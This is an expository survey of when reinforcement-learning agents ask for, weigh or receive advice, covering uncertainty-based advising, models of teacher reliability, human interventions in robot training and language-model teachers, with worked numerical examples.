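The simplest teacher gives all its advice in the first states the student meets. In Pac-Man, the advice may run out during the first few games, so the student gets no help with situations it reaches only once it plays better. Giving advice at random moments avoids this, but most of the advice goes to moves that don't matter or that the student would have chosen correctly anyway. If one move in ten matters and the student would choose correctly 60% of the time without help, only 4% of random advice changes a move that matters.

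Torrey and Taylor measured how much a state matters by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values that the teacher gives the actions available there. If the best move at a junction near a ghost is worth 500 points and the worst 100, the gap is 400. In an empty corridor it might be 10. With a threshold of 200, the teacher advises only at the junction. This is called importance advising. A teacher can give even less advice by correcting only mistakes, but then the student has to announce each move in advance, or the teacher has to predict it from the student's earlier behaviour.

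The benefit of waiting to give advice depended on the student. Pac-Man students with a detailed description of the game could eventually play well. Early advice made no significant difference to them, importance advising helped, and correcting mistakes helped most. Their best teachers spread advice over 20 games when they went by importance and 100 when they corrected mistakes. Students with a cruder description had a simpler policy to learn. Early advice helped them a lot, and their best teachers spent most of the advice budget within ten games. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best, which gives the selective methods a slight advantage.

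Importance advising also requires the teacher to watch every step, know the value of every action, and give advice without knowing what the student has already learned.

### Disagreement between value heads

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the student decide when to ask. Their method, RCMP (Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice), gives a DQN several output layers, or heads, instead of one. Each head estimates the Q-values of all the actions. The heads share the earlier layers of the network but start with different random weights, and each learns from its own target:

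target for head i = r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

For every remembered step, a random draw determines which heads train on it, so they do not all learn from the same examples. In states the agent knows well, the heads' estimates converge. In unfamiliar states, they still differ because of their random starting weights. The agent uses the average of the heads to choose its actions and their disagreement to decide whether to ask:

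uncertainty(s) = average over all actions a of the variance of Q₁(s, a), …, Qₕ(s, a)

Here h is the number of heads. Suppose an agent with three heads and two actions compares a corridor it knows with a junction it has rarely seen:

| State | Action | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Left | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.0003 |
| | Right | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.0003 |
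| Junction | Left | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.29 |
| | Right | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.08 |

The uncertainty is 0.0003 in the corridor and 0.18 at the junction. With a threshold of 0.11, which Da Silva and colleagues used in their grid experiment, the agent asks for advice only at the junction. It follows the advice and updates its Q-values from the reward as usual.

Disagreement between heads can reveal a gap in the agent's knowledge that the loss, the arbiter's measure of confidence, does not. For example, if a familiar corridor leads to an unexplored room, the heads will probably give the room different values. Because each head learns from its own estimates, these differences spread back to the corridor, where the agent can use them as a signal to ask for advice.

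The threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so an experimenter has to find a new threshold for each task. The uncertainty estimate also depends on the number of heads. With two heads, it sometimes jumped when the agent met new situations, while with 100 it fell smoothly. Da Silva and colleagues chose five because every extra head adds weights to train.

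### Tests with an optimal and a trained teacher

In the grid experiment, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for falling into a hole. When it was next to a hole, it had a 25% chance of falling in, regardless of its action. The teacher knew the optimal policy and could give advice on up to 700 steps. Once the agent became uncertain, it took advice until the end of the episode.

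Across 200 runs, RCMP learned faster than agents that received no advice or received it at random moments. It matched importance advising with less advice. RCMP stopped asking early in training, while the other two advised agents used their whole advice budget. After 1,000 episodes, the agent that received no advice had not caught up.

The other test used the Atari game Pong. Its teacher, an agent trained until it won a game 21–0, was not necessarily optimal. It could give up to 10,000 pieces of advice, according to a two-page paper by Da Silva and colleagues, *Providing Uncertainty-Based Advice for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020). RCMP again stopped asking early, and it outperformed all the other methods from about 1.5 million training steps onwards. However, the test had only 20 runs, and the published margins of error are for 60% confidence. The usual 95% margins would be more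 than twice as wide.

A teacher that can win 21–0 is not a bad one, and Da Silva and colleagues did not test any teacher that gave deliberately wrong advice. RCMP assumes that the teacher is much better than chance and cannot check this. An agent with a bad teacher would therefore follow bad advice in the states where the agent knows least. The damage is limited because the agent learns from what happens after each move and eventually stops asking.

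Later systems extend this idea. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent also trains a model of the teacher on earlier answers, and uses its uncertainty to choose between asking, consulting the model and following its own policy. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates uncertainty due to lack of experience, which an agent can reduce by learning, from the randomness of the environment.

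### Uncertainty is not always a reason to ask

An agent's value estimates can be uncertain even when they agree on which action is best. If head 3 in the example valued going right at the junction at −0.6 instead of −0.1, all three heads would rank left highest. Yet the uncertainty would rise from 0.18 to 0.24, and the agent would ask for advice that probably wouldn't change its move.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) bases the decision to ask on the value of the answer. Before asking, the agent predicts the possible answers and what it would do after each one. Suppose its own choice is worth 0.6, and there is a 30% chance that the teacher would suggest an action worth 0.9. The expected gain is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09, so a question that costs 0.1 is not worth asking. The agent also subtracts a margin for errors in its estimate, and asks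 only if the remaining gain covers the cost.

Small language models served as teachers in tests of the method. In a task where the agent had to walk to an object, it asked about 80 questions over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that always asked. It earned about 0.03 more reward per episode than an agent that never asked, while the agent that always asked did worse than the one that never asked. In a similar task, the agent still asked about 60 questions, but the method brought no measurable benefit.

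Shihab and colleagues then let other agents ask the same number of questions. Choosing the moments carefully was better than choosing them at random in only one of four comparisons, and never measurably better than asking all the questions early. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking rarely. This is consistent with the Pac-Man results, where early advice also worked well for students with a simple policy to learn. A method for timing questions therefore has to outperform an agent that asks the same number of questions early, as well as one that has no teacher. An agent that asked whenever it was uncertain also did worse than one that never asked, but its uncertainty exceeded the threshold in almost every state, so this is weak evidence about how a well-chosen threshold would perform.

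### The teacher's reliability as a hidden state

RCMP estimates the agent's uncertainty but assumes the teacher's advice is good. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) include the agent's uncertainty and the quality of the advice in one calculation. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the whole state and instead keeps a probability for every state it might be in. In their main test, Tag, the agent chases a target that it usually can't see.

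They describe a teacher by a rationality coefficient λ. The probability that the teacher suggests action a in state s is proportional to e^(λQ(s, a)). For three actions with Q-values of 5, 4 and 3, this gives:

| λ | Action worth 5 | Action worth 4 | Action worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | Below 0.0001 |

A teacher with λ at 0 picks at random, and one with λ at 5 almost always picks the best action. Unlike the consistency C in Advise, λ allows for a teacher who makes more mistakes when the actions have similar Q-values. However, the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the Q-values were ten times larger, a teacher with λ at 1 would behave like one with λ at 10 in the original task.

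The agent does not know λ, so it treats λ as another hidden part of the state. It considers five possible values (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and, after each suggestion, uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities together with its beliefs about the target.

A simplified case shows why the two belong together. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the target is to the north and a 20% chance that it is to the south. It considers the teacher equally likely to be random or good, where a good teacher points the right way 99% of the time. The teacher says "south". The four possible explanations have these weights:

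- target north, random teacher: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.200
- target north, good teacher: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.004
- target south, random teacher: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.050
- target south, good teacher: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.099

After rescaling, the chance that the target is to the south rises from 20% to 42%, and the chance that the teacher is good falls from 50% to 29%. If the target stays put and the teacher says "south" again, these chances become 55% and 44%. The agent now thinks the teacher is probably right about the target, and trusts the teacher more than it did after the first answer. The arbiter's consensus score would have fallen both times. However, as in Advise, the agent will also come to believe a teacher who keeps making the same mistake.

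In the first experiments, the agent received a free suggestion at every step. The table gives the average reward per round of Tag, where a round ends when the agent catches the target.

| Teacher's true λ | Follows every suggestion | Ignores the teacher | Infers λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.7 | −10.7 | −8.0 |
| 2 | −7.7 | −10.7 | −5.0 |
| 5 | −3.3 | −10.7 | −2.8 |

With the poor teacher (λ = 1), following every suggestion was worse than having no teacher, but the agent that inferred λ still gained 2.7 points from the same advice and did as well as an agent that knew the true λ. Following only half of the suggestions did not fix this, as an agent that did so scored −12.7 with the poor teacher and −8.0 with the good one. The pattern was the same in RockSample, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. In the larger version with the poor teacher, the agent scored 12.4 when it followed every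 suggestion, 21.6 when it ignored the teacher and 23.6 when it inferred λ.

### A teacher whose reliability drifts

Teachers get tired and sensors wear out, so the agent can assume that λ has a small chance of changing at each step. Asmar and Kochenderfer set this chance at 5%, split equally among the other four values. If an agent is certain that a teacher's λ is 5 and hears nothing new, one step later it will assign a probability of 95% to that value and 1.25% to each of the others.

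In a test in Tag, the teacher's true λ changed at set times. When the teacher got worse, the agent that allowed for change soon recovered, while one that assumed a constant λ took much longer. Many good suggestions had made the second agent so confident in the teacher that it needed a lot of bad ones to change its estimate of the teacher.

Allowing for change also makes the agent forget. At a rate of 5% per step, its knowledge of the teacher almost disappears after about 33 steps (roughly one round) without a suggestion. A lower rate would preserve more of that knowledge but make the agent slower to respond to real changes. Asmar and Kochenderfer also point out that reliability often changes for a reason, such as a new operator taking over, which a constant rate cannot represent.

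### Asking as an action with a price

In the remaining experiments, the agent received advice from the teacher only if it asked. Asking is one more action that the agent compares with moving or searching. In Tag, the agent stands still while it asks, and the target may move away. In RockSample, the agent loses 1 point for each question. The experimenter can also limit the number of questions by adding a counter of remaining questions to the state. An agent with one question left can then work out whether to use it now or save it.

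The table shows the average reward per round of Tag with unlimited questions, and the number of questions in brackets. An agent that never asked scored −10.8.

| Teacher's true λ | Infers a constant λ | Infers a changing λ | Assumes λ is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.3 (0.3) | −12.6 (5.8) | −15.0 (21.6) |
| 1 | −11.0 (5.3) | −11.1 (6.4) | −11.7 (9.2) |
| 2 | −9.1 (4.5) | −9.2 (4.5) | −9.4 (5.7) |
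| 5 | −7.4 (3.2) | −7.4 (3.0) | −7.3 (3.5) |
| 10 | −7.1 (3.0) | −7.2 (2.8) | −7.1 (3.2) |

With a random teacher, the agent that assumed its teacher was good asked about 22 questions per round and needed 85 steps to catch the target, compared with 35 for the agent that never asked. The agent that inferred λ and assumed it was constant quickly gave up on the random teacher. The agent that allowed λ to change kept checking whether the teacher had improved, and lost another 1.4 points by doing so.

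When λ was 1, both agents that inferred the teacher's reliability did slightly worse than the agent that never asked for advice. The same teacher had clearly helped when its advice took no turns, but here the benefit didn't make up for the turns used to ask. Even an agent that knew λ was 1 only matched the agent that never asked.

In RockSample, the agents that inferred λ never asked a question, even when the teacher was excellent. An agent that assumed λ was 5 earned 11.8 points with the best teacher, compared with 10.2 for one that never asked. Asmar and Kochenderfer regard not asking as rational because the expected information did not justify it. But an agent that starts out too doubtful to ask never gets the evidence that would change its beliefs, so those initial beliefs can permanently keep it from asking.

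They also tried a teacher that did not follow the λ model. Like a sensor near the walls of the Tag grid, it gave a direction only when the target was close to certain walls and the agent was not. The agent that allowed for change scored −7.4 with about three questions per round, well above the −10.8 it would have scored alone. These hints were incomplete but not misleading, so the test doesn't show what happens with a teacher whose mistakes follow a pattern. None of the five values of λ is negative, so an agent can learn to ignore a teacher who is usually wrong but cannot learn to reverse the advice the way Yamagata and colleagues' agent does.

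The method's main limitation is that the agent needs a complete model of the task, including how every action changes the state and what reward it brings. The agent also needs the Q-values, because they determine what a teacher with a given λ would suggest, so the experimenters solved each task without questions beforehand. The teacher therefore helps the agent find out where things are rather than learn how to play. Tag and RockSample are small enough to solve on a laptop, but a DQN in a maze starts without this knowledge, and its early Q-values would make a good teacher look irrational.

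### A plausible rule and a few questions

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) compared advice on request with a rule supplied in advance. Its agents describe a game by its objects and the relations between them, such as "left of the ladder", instead of by its pixels. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb ladders to reach her baby. The researchers gave the agent a rule to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and raised the Q-value of going up accordingly. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in a loop.

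The researchers scored each learned policy by the share of rules it satisfied from a reference list written by the language model GPT-5. In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, the agent satisfied all three rules with no advice, with the ladder rule alone or with shaped rewards alone. With the ladder rule and shaped rewards combined, it satisfied only two, or 67%.

In the alternative, the agent finishes each round of training by asking for advice about the state where its policy is least certain, measured by entropy. It could ask three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest, a submarine game. The expert names the best actions and may explain why. In Seaquest, the expert might advise the agent to go up because oxygen is low, and the agent then applies the advice in every state with low oxygen.

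| Advice | Kangaroo with an enemy | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Ladder rule in advance | 25% | Not tested |
| On request, action only | 75% | 44% |
| On request, with the reason | 100% | 75% |

These are large improvements for so few questions, but the Kangaroo list has only four rules, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the expert's answers covered several situations while the ladder rule covered only one, and no agent received the same answers at random moments. Golivand and colleagues also raise the Q-value of advised actions when the agent asks, so a bad answer could in principle produce another loop. The agent can guard against this by phasing out stored advice through probabilistic policy reuse, as Bignold and colleagues' agent does.

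### A guarantee for an agent that asks for help

All of these agents can recover from mistakes because a new game begins after each one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can never start over. In the paper's basic example, one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. An agent can't find out which is which without risking the low reward, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result on its own. The paper's agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state.

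The agent learns a policy from the mentor's earlier answers and applies a simple rule at each step:

1. Work out which action the learned policy would take.
2. Among the unfamiliar states where it had to ask before, find the nearest one in which the mentor took that action.
3. If this state is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor and copy the answer. Otherwise, take the action.

The agent also sometimes asks for advice at random, so that the learned policy keeps improving. The set distance shrinks as the planned number of steps T grows.

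Plaut and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's regret, which is the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and what the agent earns. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the expected regret and the expected number of questions both grow no faster than

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero as T grows. The agent ends up nearly as good as the mentor and hardly ever needs to ask.

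The proof rests on several assumptions:

- What the mentor does in one state works almost as well in a similar state, and any loss is at most proportional to the distance between them.
- The agent sees the full state and can measure these distances exactly.
- The mentor follows one fixed policy and answers every question.
- This policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. (The proof measures complexity by the VC dimension if chance spreads the next state widely enough, and by the stricter Littlestone dimension if not.)

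The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the guarantee only covers how well the agent does compared with the mentor. The agent learns nothing from rewards, so if the mentor's actions lead to disaster, the agent may repeat them. In this respect it depends more on its teacher than a Q-learning agent does.

The guarantee also weakens as states get more complicated. Over a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions (3% of steps) when n is 1, and about 534,000 (53%) when n is 10. Halving the 53% share would take about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

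If no mentor is available, an agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that may abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar and otherwise uses a policy that works well in familiar ones. Its average regret per step approaches zero if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. No algorithm can achieve this if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.

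## Robots whose operators step in inconsistently

The agents described so far use their own rules to decide when to listen to a person. In much of current robot training, an operator decides instead, watching the robot and taking over the controls when something seems to be going wrong. The program still determines what the robot learns from each takeover, which is difficult mainly because operators are inconsistent. Even one person watching the same scene twice may step in at different moments.

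### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

Most later systems are compared with HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. HIL-SERL uses camera images and the robot arm's own sensors to learn tasks such as pushing a memory card into its slot.

A DQN compares the Q-values of a short list of actions, but an arm can move and rotate by any amount in six dimensions. HIL-SERL therefore trains two networks for the arm, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that learns to choose movements with high estimated Q-values. It uses a DQN only for the gripper, which can open, close or stay as it is.

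Training has five steps:

1. The operator steers the robot through the task for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on them then supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot practises. When the operator moves a 3D mouse, their movement replaces the robot's until they let go.
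4. The program saves the operator's steps in both the demonstration store and a general store, and the robot's own steps only in the general store.
5. A separate process draws half of each training batch from each store, updates the networks and regularly sends the robot a new policy.

Drawing equally from the two stores gives human steps extra weight. If the general store holds 30,000 steps and the demonstration store 3,000, training uses a step from a takeover 11 times as often as one of the robot's own. The robot does not simply copy these steps, because learning is off-policy and the critic estimates the value of a clumsy correction from what happened next.

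Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeatedly guiding the robot all the way to success, especially early on, because the critic then overestimates values. Presumably the critic credits the robot's own untested movements with successes that the operator produced.

### Training times and the value of corrections

With HIL-SERL, most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt with two arms took 6 hours. The robot then succeeded in all 100 trials of each individual task and all 10 trials of a complete shelf assembly. Imitation learning, usually given a similar amount of human help, had an average success rate of about 50%. Robots trained with HIL-SERL were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation learning.

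On three tasks, the researchers tested an agent that received only demonstrations and no corrections. They gave it 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number.

| Task | No human data | Demonstrations only | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections were decisive in the two precise assembly tasks. Flipping is a quick throw that an operator can hardly correct midway. But the tests involved little variation. For example, the memory card's starting position varied within a 4-centimetre range.

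### What the moment of a takeover reveals

HIL-SERL learns from what the operator does after stepping in, but the decision to step in is also informative. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) used that decision as the only reward signal. The robot gets a reward of −1 for its last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. They give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Penalising the takeover teaches the car to avoid the situation, whereas copying the driver would teach it to brake hard.

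The tests used simulated operators of varying skill. In a walking task, one operator scored only about 20% of the reference level. Agents trained with its help reached 103% of that level if it stepped in when its own action was clearly better than the agent's, but 19% if it stepped in at random. Well-timed takeovers can therefore help even if the corrections are poor.

Real people do not seem to follow this timing rule. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) uses a similar model, in which errors build up until they reach the operator's threshold.

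A penalty on the last step may punish an action that was no worse than the ones before it. Q-learning reduces this problem by passing part of the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.97, a step ten moves earlier can still receive about 74% of the penalty.

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give a bonus to the operator's steps. This could teach the robot to get stuck so that the operator takes over. To prevent that, they estimate future reward with a second critic trained without the bonus, so the bonus cannot spread back to the steps that led to the takeover. Their method achieved 10–50% higher success than the methods they compared it with.

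### Why the same action leads to different returns

Two operators in *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. For both, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate of ten decisions per second, a 3.3-second difference would shift a penalty by 33 steps.

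GAINS gives the robot 10 points for success and subtracts 1 for a safety violation or for the step just before the operator takes over. On real robots, it also subtracts 0.05 for any other step. Suppose a robot pushes a box towards the edge of a table. An attentive operator takes over at once, and the push receives −1. On another attempt, the operator reacts late, the robot corrects itself, and the push leads to a success worth 9 points after discounting. The same action in the same state therefore has two different returns (total discounted rewards).

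If both outcomes are equally common, an ordinary critic learns the average, 4, which never occurs. GAINS uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which the critic estimates the range of possible returns. For each action, it outputs 25 quantiles. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the value that the return falls below one time in ten.

For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles near the bottom of the range. For the 90% quantile, the loss reverses these weights. GAINS trains two such critics and drops the two highest of their 50 estimates when it calculates targets, which limits overestimation.

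The loss squares errors of up to 10 points, which pulls the numbers towards the average, so they are not exact quantiles. In the box example, the true 10% quantile is −1, but the loss gives 0. The critic still separates risky actions from safe ones, but it understates how bad the worst outcomes are.

### Choosing by the lower tail

Before each step, GAINS draws several possible movements from the actor. For each one, it averages only the quantiles below a set threshold, and the robot makes the movement with the highest average.

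Suppose a robot can push a connector in quickly or align it slowly first. The quick push succeeds eight times in ten and earns 9 points after discounting. In the other two cases, the operator takes over and time runs out, so the robot scores −1. Slow alignment always works, but it takes longer, so it earns 6 points after discounting.

| Movement | Average of all returns | Average of the lowest 50% | Average of the lowest 70% |
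|---|---|---|---|
| Quick push | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Slow alignment | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

An agent that chooses by average return pushes quickly, while one that considers only the lowest half of the returns (a threshold of 50%) aligns the connector first. At a threshold of 70%, the agent pushes quickly again. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used 50% for two simulated tasks and 70% for the other two. A threshold of 90% made learning less efficient on both tasks they tested, and 10% slowed it on one.

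This caution affects only which movements the robot chooses during practice, because the actor still learns from averages. If a nervous operator sometimes interrupts a harmless movement, the robot may avoid it unnecessarily, because the lower tail gives those interruptions more weight than the average would.

### Four simulated tasks and two real robots

In the simulated tests, people decided when to step in, but trained programs supplied the corrective movements. The tasks were picking up a cube, opening a cabinet, pushing three boxes to their targets and straightening a rope. The tests compared GAINS with HIL-SERL, RLIF (which also received the rewards for success and safety), and two methods that rely more on imitation, AWAC and Sirius.

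GAINS reached 94% success on the box task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that it beat RLIF by 44%, HIL-SERL by 67%, AWAC by 63% and Sirius by 75%, presumably in percentage points. It also clearly led on the rope task. On the two easier tasks, AWAC did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other three methods, probably because the programs' corrections were good enough to imitate. When the researchers disturbed the robots' movements, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average, 43% more than HIL-SERL.

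The tests on real robots used a UR5 arm to pick up a spoon and a Franka arm to insert a USB plug. GAINS exceeded 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes and completed the tasks faster than the human demonstrations. RLIF did badly with the plug, perhaps because the operator could not see the contact clearly and stepped in late. These success rates come from the latest ten training episodes in each of three runs, so they are less precise than HIL-SERL's results from 100 trials.

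Removing the cautious choice of movements lowered success on the box task by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. Replacing the distribution with a single value also lowered success. Reducing the range of squared errors from 10 points to 1 lowered success by 30.7%, because the agent then learned too slowly from its rare successes. Much of the advantage therefore depends on matching the loss to the size of the reward.

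The comparison has two weaknesses. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used GAINS to train the programs that made corrections in the box and rope tasks, which may have favoured GAINS on the tasks where it did best. They also never compared consistent operators with inconsistent ones. Returns vary for other reasons, such as the robot's random exploration. The tests therefore show that GAINS learns well from takeovers, but not that it does so by coping with bad timing.

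### Correcting a faulty success detector

HIL-SERL's success classifier stays fixed while the robot learns. If the lighting changes, it may reward failures or miss successes. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the classifier on the operator's confirmations. Images that the operator confirms count as successes, and all others count provisionally as failures. The classifier's own predictions never become positive labels, so it cannot reinforce its own false positives. Filters for wrong labels, by contrast, have to find errors without new answers from the person.

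After the scene had changed several times, the updated classifier agreed with the operator's labels about 96% of the time when a robot pushed sweets, compared with 46% for the fixed classifier. When a robot put away medicine boxes, they agreed 91% and 40% of the time, respectively. These percentages do not measure true accuracy, because the program treats a success as a failure if the operator forgets to confirm it. The corrections also affect only new experience, because the program does not change wrong rewards it has already stored.

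Under changed lighting, EvoHIL succeeded in 93% of trials with the sweets and 73% with the boxes, compared with 20% and 15% for HIL-SERL. But only EvoHIL was trained further on artificially relit images, and it also moved the robot more smoothly. Without the updated classifier, EvoHIL still reached 70% and 47%, so the classifier accounts for about a third to a half of the improvement.

### Replacing the operator after one demonstration

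Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that constant human attention limits how far robot training can scale. Operators get tired, react inconsistently and cost money for every hour of training. Their system, AutoSERL, replaces takeovers with three rules based on a single demonstration:

- If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the program moves it back, but only to a point further along.
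- If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, all help stops.

The table gives the shortest training time after which each system succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
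| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

AutoSERL was faster on the three hanging tasks, slower on one and equal on two. This shows that simple rules can replace an operator's corrections. It does not test the argument about scale, because the longest session with an operator lasted 70 minutes and the researchers did not measure tiredness or labour. People also still had to choose the recovery points and judge success by hand during training.

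The tasks suit the rules well because each involves one held object and one target, and the starting positions did not vary in these comparisons. When the researchers varied the position of the power plug by up to 3 centimetres, they compared AutoSERL only with a system that received no corrections during training. They acknowledge that one demonstration is not enough for a robot to recover from many different kinds of failure.

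In the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined when the automatic interventions never stopped, partly because the robot came to depend on them. This suggests another reason to limit help, since a human operator who keeps correcting a competent robot might cause the same problem.

Other systems reduce the operator's role without removing it. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a large pretrained model to estimate the robot's progress, which raised success rates on four tasks from about 30% to 90% within 200 episodes. Adding human help made learning about 50% more efficient. *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates much of the assistance but still lets a person override the robot for safety.

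### What carries over to discrete advice

A maze agent with four possible moves could also store advised steps separately and train on them more often. Learning a distribution of returns would work too, since researchers first developed the method mainly for discrete actions. A wide distribution shows that outcomes vary, which is not always a reason to ask for help. The agent may know from long experience that a move has unpredictable results, and advice would then add little. Disagreement between value heads, by contrast, shows that the agent lacks experience.

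The consistency C is harder to apply to robots. In a maze, a teacher who names one of four moves is right or wrong, and the agent can choose between conflicting advice by majority vote. Two robot operators will almost never make exactly the same movement, and both may be right. For example, one might grasp an object from the left and the other from the right, and a robot that averages the two grasps may miss the object.

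The arbiter sometimes randomly ignores its teacher's advice, which loses a few points in a maze but could destroy equipment if a robot's operator is trying to prevent a collision. For safety, a robot has to obey an operator's corrections when they are given, though it can give an unreliable operator's corrections less weight in training.

The arbiter also cannot learn from the timing of advice, because it chooses when to ask. A maze agent could learn from the timing if its teacher were free to interrupt, but it would also have to work out what the teacher's silence means, as agents that learn from praise and criticism must.

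## Language models in the teacher's place

A robot's operator gets tired and looks away, but a language model can advise an agent at every step, so the agent rarely has to work out what a lack of feedback means. Wrong advice is the greater danger, because language models often give it with high confidence. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) estimated the uncertainty of each piece of a model's advice and made the agent rely less on uncertain advice. Harrison also worked on the 2017 arbiter.

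### Advice in ordinary sentences

Earlier work used language to carry advice from one map to another. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, trained a translation network on sentences describing moves in Frogger, each paired with the move and the three-by-three grid around the frog. On a new map, the network gave each action a probability, and the agent multiplied it by the probability from its own Q-values, as in Advise. A temperature τ rose during training and gradually flattened the network's probabilities, so the agent relied on advice at first and on experience later. If the network's scores for two actions differ by 2, the better one is 55 times as likely at a τ of 0.5 but only 1.2 times as likely at a τ of 10.

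Agents with this advice learned faster on three new maps than agents without it. The sentences came from a grammar that used a random rule 20% or 40% of the time. On the simpler versions of two maps, agents did better with the 40% rate, perhaps because the network had memorised too much of the 20% set.

*Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2021) used 1,935 explanations written by people. One network produced advice for the current screen, and another used the screen and that advice to score each action. The agent combined these scores with its own, and the weight of the advice fell by 0.2 every 2,000 episodes until it reached zero after about 6,000. In one test, the only rewards were 400 points for reaching the goal and −20 for dying. The agent without advice learned to avoid dying by doing nothing, while the advised agent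 reached the goal and still could after the advice ended.

### Dropout as a measure of uncertainty

A fixed timetable gives good and bad advice the same weight. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison wanted the weight to vary by state. Their task was UnlockPickup, from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, in which the agent picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. The teacher was BERT, a small language model from 2018. They trained it on 21,500 states, each labeled with the best action by a program that had the solution. After training, BERT matched the program's action 90% of the time.

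At each step, BERT receives a description of the grid and assigns a probability to each of five actions. The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly, so unlike a deep Q-network, it has a probability for each action.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units. Programmers normally use it only in training, but Shoaeinaeini and Harrison left it on at a rate of 10% while BERT generated advice, and ran the same description through the network several times. Each pass in effect uses a slightly different network. The passes should give similar advice if BERT has learned a situation well, but may differ if it hasn't, much as value heads give different estimates in states an agent has rarely visited.

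Here is an example with three passes:

| | Left | Right | Forward | Pick up | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pass 2 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pass 3 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Teacher's average | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
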